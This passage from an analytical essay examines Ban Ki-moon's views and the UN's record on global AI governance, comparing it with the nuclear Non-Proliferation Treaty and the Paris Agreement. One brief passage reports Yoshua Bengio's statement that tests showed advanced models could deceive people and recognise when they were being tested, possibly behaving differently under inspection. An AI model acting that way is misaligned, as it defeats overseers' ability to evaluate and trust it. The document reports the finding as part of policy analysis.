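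In 2019 Ban told the Security Council that the risk of nuclear conflict was higher than it had been in several decades. He warned that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could undermine the NPT by failing to make progress on disarmament. They promised to pursue disarmament under the treaty, but no inspectors verify whether they do.

Ban has not applied this warning to AI, but it suggests a problem for any treaty that lets the United States and China keep building the most powerful systems while everyone else renounces them and accepts inspections. The other countries would soon ask when the leaders' obligations began. Belfield's chip agreement could provoke the same complaint if the exporting countries decided who deserved chips. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist controls that increase US power over them. The drafters could reduce the resentment by requiring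 the leaders to accept the same inspections as everyone else and by specifying amounts and dates for the promised benefits, whereas the NPT sets no deadline for disarmament.

An unequal treaty can last. The NPT has been in force for 56 years and has 191 parties, even though the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. But an AI agency would probably depend more on countries' goodwill than the IAEA does, because a resentful country could hide a few thousand chips more easily than an enrichment plant.

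The 2026 NPT review conference gave some support to Ban's warning, though disarmament was not the main reason it failed. Guterres opened the meeting by saying that the treaty must evolve to survive the age of AI (United Nations, 2026). On 22 May, after four weeks of talks in New York, the conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a separate decision on improving the review process (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

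Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume other countries would keep their promises regardless. Ban had told the Security Council something similar seven years earlier. Nakamitsu also stressed that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that an early draft mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons. That passage was not in the final version, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

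## Climate diplomacy and the UN's own AI bodies

The treaty most closely associated with Ban is the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015. Unlike the NPT, it has no inspectors and lets each country decide how much to do. Countries submit a new target for greenhouse gas emissions every five years, and each target is supposed to go further than the last. They also report regularly on their emissions and progress, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years governments compare their combined effort with the shared aim of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

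The Paris Agreement legally requires countries to set a climate target and report on it, but not to meet it. A committee can advise a country that falls behind but cannot punish it, and any country can leave with a year's notice. The weakness was partly deliberate, because binding targets would probably have forced President Barack Obama to seek approval from a hostile US Senate.

### Ban's lessons from Paris

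Ban thinks political will matters most. In his Shanghai speech, Ban (2026) recalled that President Xi Jinping invited him and President Obama to Hangzhou just before the G20 summit of September 2016, where both presidents handed him the documents by which their countries joined the Paris Agreement. To take effect, the agreement needed at least 55 countries producing 55% of global emissions. By Ban's figures, China and the United States together produced 36%. He then hurried to win over the European Union, and the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas the International Criminal Court's treaty had needed almost four years.

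Ban said he doubted that the Paris Agreement would exist even now without Xi's initiative. In Manila the year before, he had said that climate progress depended on the collective will of humanity and not on a single leader, InsiderPH reported. His Hangzhou story doesn't fit well with that statement, since two presidents brought the agreement into force early and a later one, Donald Trump, has taken the United States out of it twice. Ban called the withdrawal irresponsible.

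Ban cited climate finance as another example of missing political will. Kwon reported that, in the 2023 interview with Robinson, Ban complained that rich countries had not fully met their promise of $100 billion for developing countries after 14 years. They had promised that amount every year from 2020 and first reached it in 2022, but the figures confirming this did not appear until 2024.

Political will can explain almost any success or failure after the event, so it is little help in designing a treaty. Ban's own story also supports using a favourable moment to create obligations that are harder to abandon, as The Elders wanted to do for AI in 2023. The will existed in Washington in 2016 but was gone a year later, and nothing in the Paris Agreement could hold the United States to what Obama had accepted. But stricter obligations might have kept the United States out of the agreement from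 the start.

### What a similar agreement would offer AI

Ban has discussed AI and the Paris Agreement in the same speech, but he is not known to have compared them. Any lesson for AI from the agreement is therefore an inference from how it works, and Ban may not agree with it.

Governments would find a Paris-style agreement on AI much easier to join than a treaty with inspectors. Each could declare which systems it tests before release, who tests them and what happens when one fails, and then report on the results and on serious accidents. They would not have to agree on a single limit on computation first. Negotiators could also adapt the Paris emissions threshold, so that the agreement took effect only once its members had 55% of the world's advanced computing power. It probably could not start without the United States under that rule.

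Such an agreement would lack a minimum standard as well as inspections, so a government could promise whatever its companies were already doing. Governments can add up emissions in tonnes, and outsiders can estimate them from fuel use, but AI risk has no common unit, and developers hold much of the evidence about their own models.

Partial success also helps less with some AI risks than with climate change. If countries producing a tenth of the world's emissions do nothing, the planet warms somewhat more. But weak rules in one country could be enough to let someone engineer a pandemic. Targets that countries set for themselves would suit slower problems, such as unequal access to AI, better than the catastrophes that worried The Elders.

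### What The Elders asked for after 2023

On 15 February 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking world leaders to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI (The Elders, 2024). They wanted governments to start building global governance of AI to keep it from becoming "a runaway risk". They asked for a pandemic treaty and new arms control talks, but mentioned no agency or AI treaty. The Elders were also less certain than in 2023, writing that nobody yet knew how significant the emerging risks of AI would be.

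The letter's omission of the agency is weak evidence that Ban changed his mind. More than 150 public figures from nearly 60 countries co-signed the letter, and a text that so many people must agree on is a poor place for institutional detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* now has 2,672 signatures.

In a comment accompanying the letter, Ban called for a revival of multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states under shared rules. He wrote about the letter again a month later. *We need to see an urgent change of direction in global decision-making* describes meetings at the Munich Security Conference about Ukraine, Gaza, nuclear arms control and a pandemic accord, and does not mention AI.

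In October 2024, after governments had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, The Elders issued another statement on AI, which Ban signed. They again called AI an existential threat without proper global governance. They now said this governance needed "meaningful and enforceable regulation", but did not say who would enforce it. They supported two proposed UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. They also welcomed the idea that the UN should play "a connecting role" among existing efforts such as the AI safety summits, which is a much smaller role than inspecting laboratories.

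Ban had stepped down by 2026, so The Elders' current position is not necessarily his. In *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, Santos told a meeting at the Vatican that The Elders were deeply concerned that AI had no binding global governance mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out their programme, The Elders ask governments to work towards "a global norm-setting body" and to create new legal frameworks where necessary. Such a body would differ from the IAEA, which is valuable mainly for checking whether states follow rules rather than for writing them.

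The Elders seem to have postponed the agency rather than dropped it. They have not withdrawn the 2023 proposal, and Santos's complaint makes most sense if they still want something binding. But none of these later texts includes a request for inspectors or mentions the ILC, and Ban endorsed the weaker requests of 2024.

### What the UN built

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity and could only give advice. Eleven months later, the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. The report also found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had joined all of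 them.

They did not recommend an agency. They cited the practical challenges of building large international institutions, and focused on near-term opportunities and risks because they did not know whether the utopian or the dystopian predictions about AI were more likely. But if the risks became more acute, they wrote, AI might need institutions with more authority, able to monitor, verify and enforce. Guterres, who had favoured an agency like the IAEA in June 2023, said he fully supported the recommendations, according to the United Nations.

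In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the recommended bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* describes the Panel's job as assessing the science and the Dialogue's as discussing the issues. The Advisory Body had compared their relationship to that between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, and the annual UN climate conference.

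Unlike the climate conference, which negotiates treaties and follows up on them, the Global Dialogue has no AI treaty to follow up. The UN has copied the scientific panel and the meeting from climate diplomacy, but not the agreement that requires countries to set targets and report. Its arrangements for AI are therefore weaker than the Paris Agreement, which is itself weaker than the nuclear system.

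The General Assembly appoints the Scientific Panel's 40 experts, who serve independently of governments and companies. They publish an annual report, but they cannot inspect a laboratory or oblige anyone to act on their findings. According to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, they warned in June 2026 that AI might do catastrophic harm, whether or not people use it maliciously. This warning is much closer to The Elders' view than to the Advisory Body's caution. It may also meet the Advisory Body's condition for reconsidering a stronger institution, although the Advisory Body never defined how acute the risks would have to be.

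Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said tests had shown that advanced models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. Any future AI inspectorate might therefore face a problem that nuclear inspectors don't have with uranium, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discussed AI's risks, unequal access and human oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and has no power to inspect or bind its participants. Its main achievement so far is its attendance, which Guterres later said included 111 countries that had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The next session is in New York in May 2027. The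 Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year, at which states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.

Funding for AI in developing countries is also a problem. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network, and he promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global fund. Experience with the $100 billion climate promise suggests that such a fund will need firm commitments with deadlines.

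### Guterres's call for independent oversight

In November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown co-hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry out these measures alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

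The framework Guterres called for is closer to The Elders' 2023 proposal than anything the UN has set up, but he did not say whether it should be a treaty, who would carry out the oversight or what would happen to a company that refused access. His one-year deadline leaves very little time for a treaty. Governments took four years to negotiate the Paris Agreement, even though it let them set their own targets. If they meet his deadline, they will probably produce a political agreement that depends on national laws and voluntary cooperation from companies.

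Other speakers at Bridgetown suggested using access to markets instead. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of sale. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed making market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Such conditions would not need a UN treaty, but they would work far better for the European Union than for Barbados, because companies would find it much harder to give up the EU market.

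During the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States is now a more serious obstacle to global AI governance than lack of attention. In September, Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The Elders had rejected that approach in 2023.

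Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework. The Security Council had not agreed on one by 1 December, when Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported the result of the Council's tenth informal poll. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica came first with eleven votes in favour and four against, but any permanent member can veto a candidate.

### Ban's defence of the UN

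In June 2026, Ban opened a discussion among six of the candidates for UN secretary-general at the Jeju Forum in South Korea. They included Grynspan and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. It was a good setting for raising an AI agency, because Grossi ran the body that The Elders wanted to copy, and the forum's main theme that year included the effects of AI and the need for global governance, according to The Korea Times' *UN secretary-general candidates to speak at Jeju Forum next week* (2026). But Ban began with his own experience of seeking the job, according to GWL Voices (2026), a co-organiser. He is not known to have brought up AI.

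In another speech at Jeju, Ban criticised American policy unusually sharply. According to Xinhua's *Multilateralism facing severe challenges* (2026), he said that Trump's decision to leave many UN-related and other international organisations made him "particularly angry", and that no country, however powerful, could thrive in isolation. Ban did not connect this argument to AI, but it applies there too, since the United States is home to many of the companies that an international body would most need to oversee.

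His other recent defences of the UN follow the same pattern. At the Boao Forum's conference in March 2025, he warned of a growing "global governance deficit" and said countries should follow the UN Charter, not the law of the jungle. *Boao Forum highlights role of multilateralism* (Cao, 2025) reports no remark by Ban on AI, although the session followed up on the summit that adopted the Global Digital Compact. In a keynote in Kazakhstan the same year, he said that no country could solve global challenges alone, according to the United Nations in Kazakhstan.

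Ban came closest to discussing AI in an October 2025 interview before a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group. In Xinhua's *Former UN chief urges APEC to champion multilateralism, regional cooperation*, he asked the group's members to work together on digital standards, climate action and supply chains. Digital standards could include rules for testing AI, but they could equally mean rules for electronic payments. He also praised China's Global Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi proposed that year, and said China showed leadership in digital governance.

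Ban gave that interview, and spoke in Boao and Shanghai, as chairman of the China-based Boao Forum, and Xinhua is China's state news agency. His praise of China therefore warrants some caution. There is less reason to doubt his support for the UN, because he held that position long before he became chairman and has also defended the UN in South Korea, Kazakhstan and the Philippines.

Ban praised Xi's initiative partly for its respect for sovereignty. China often uses that principle to resist outside scrutiny, and an AI agency on the nuclear model would need to send inspectors into Chinese data centres as well as American ones. Ban has not explained how he would reconcile respect for sovereignty with such inspections.
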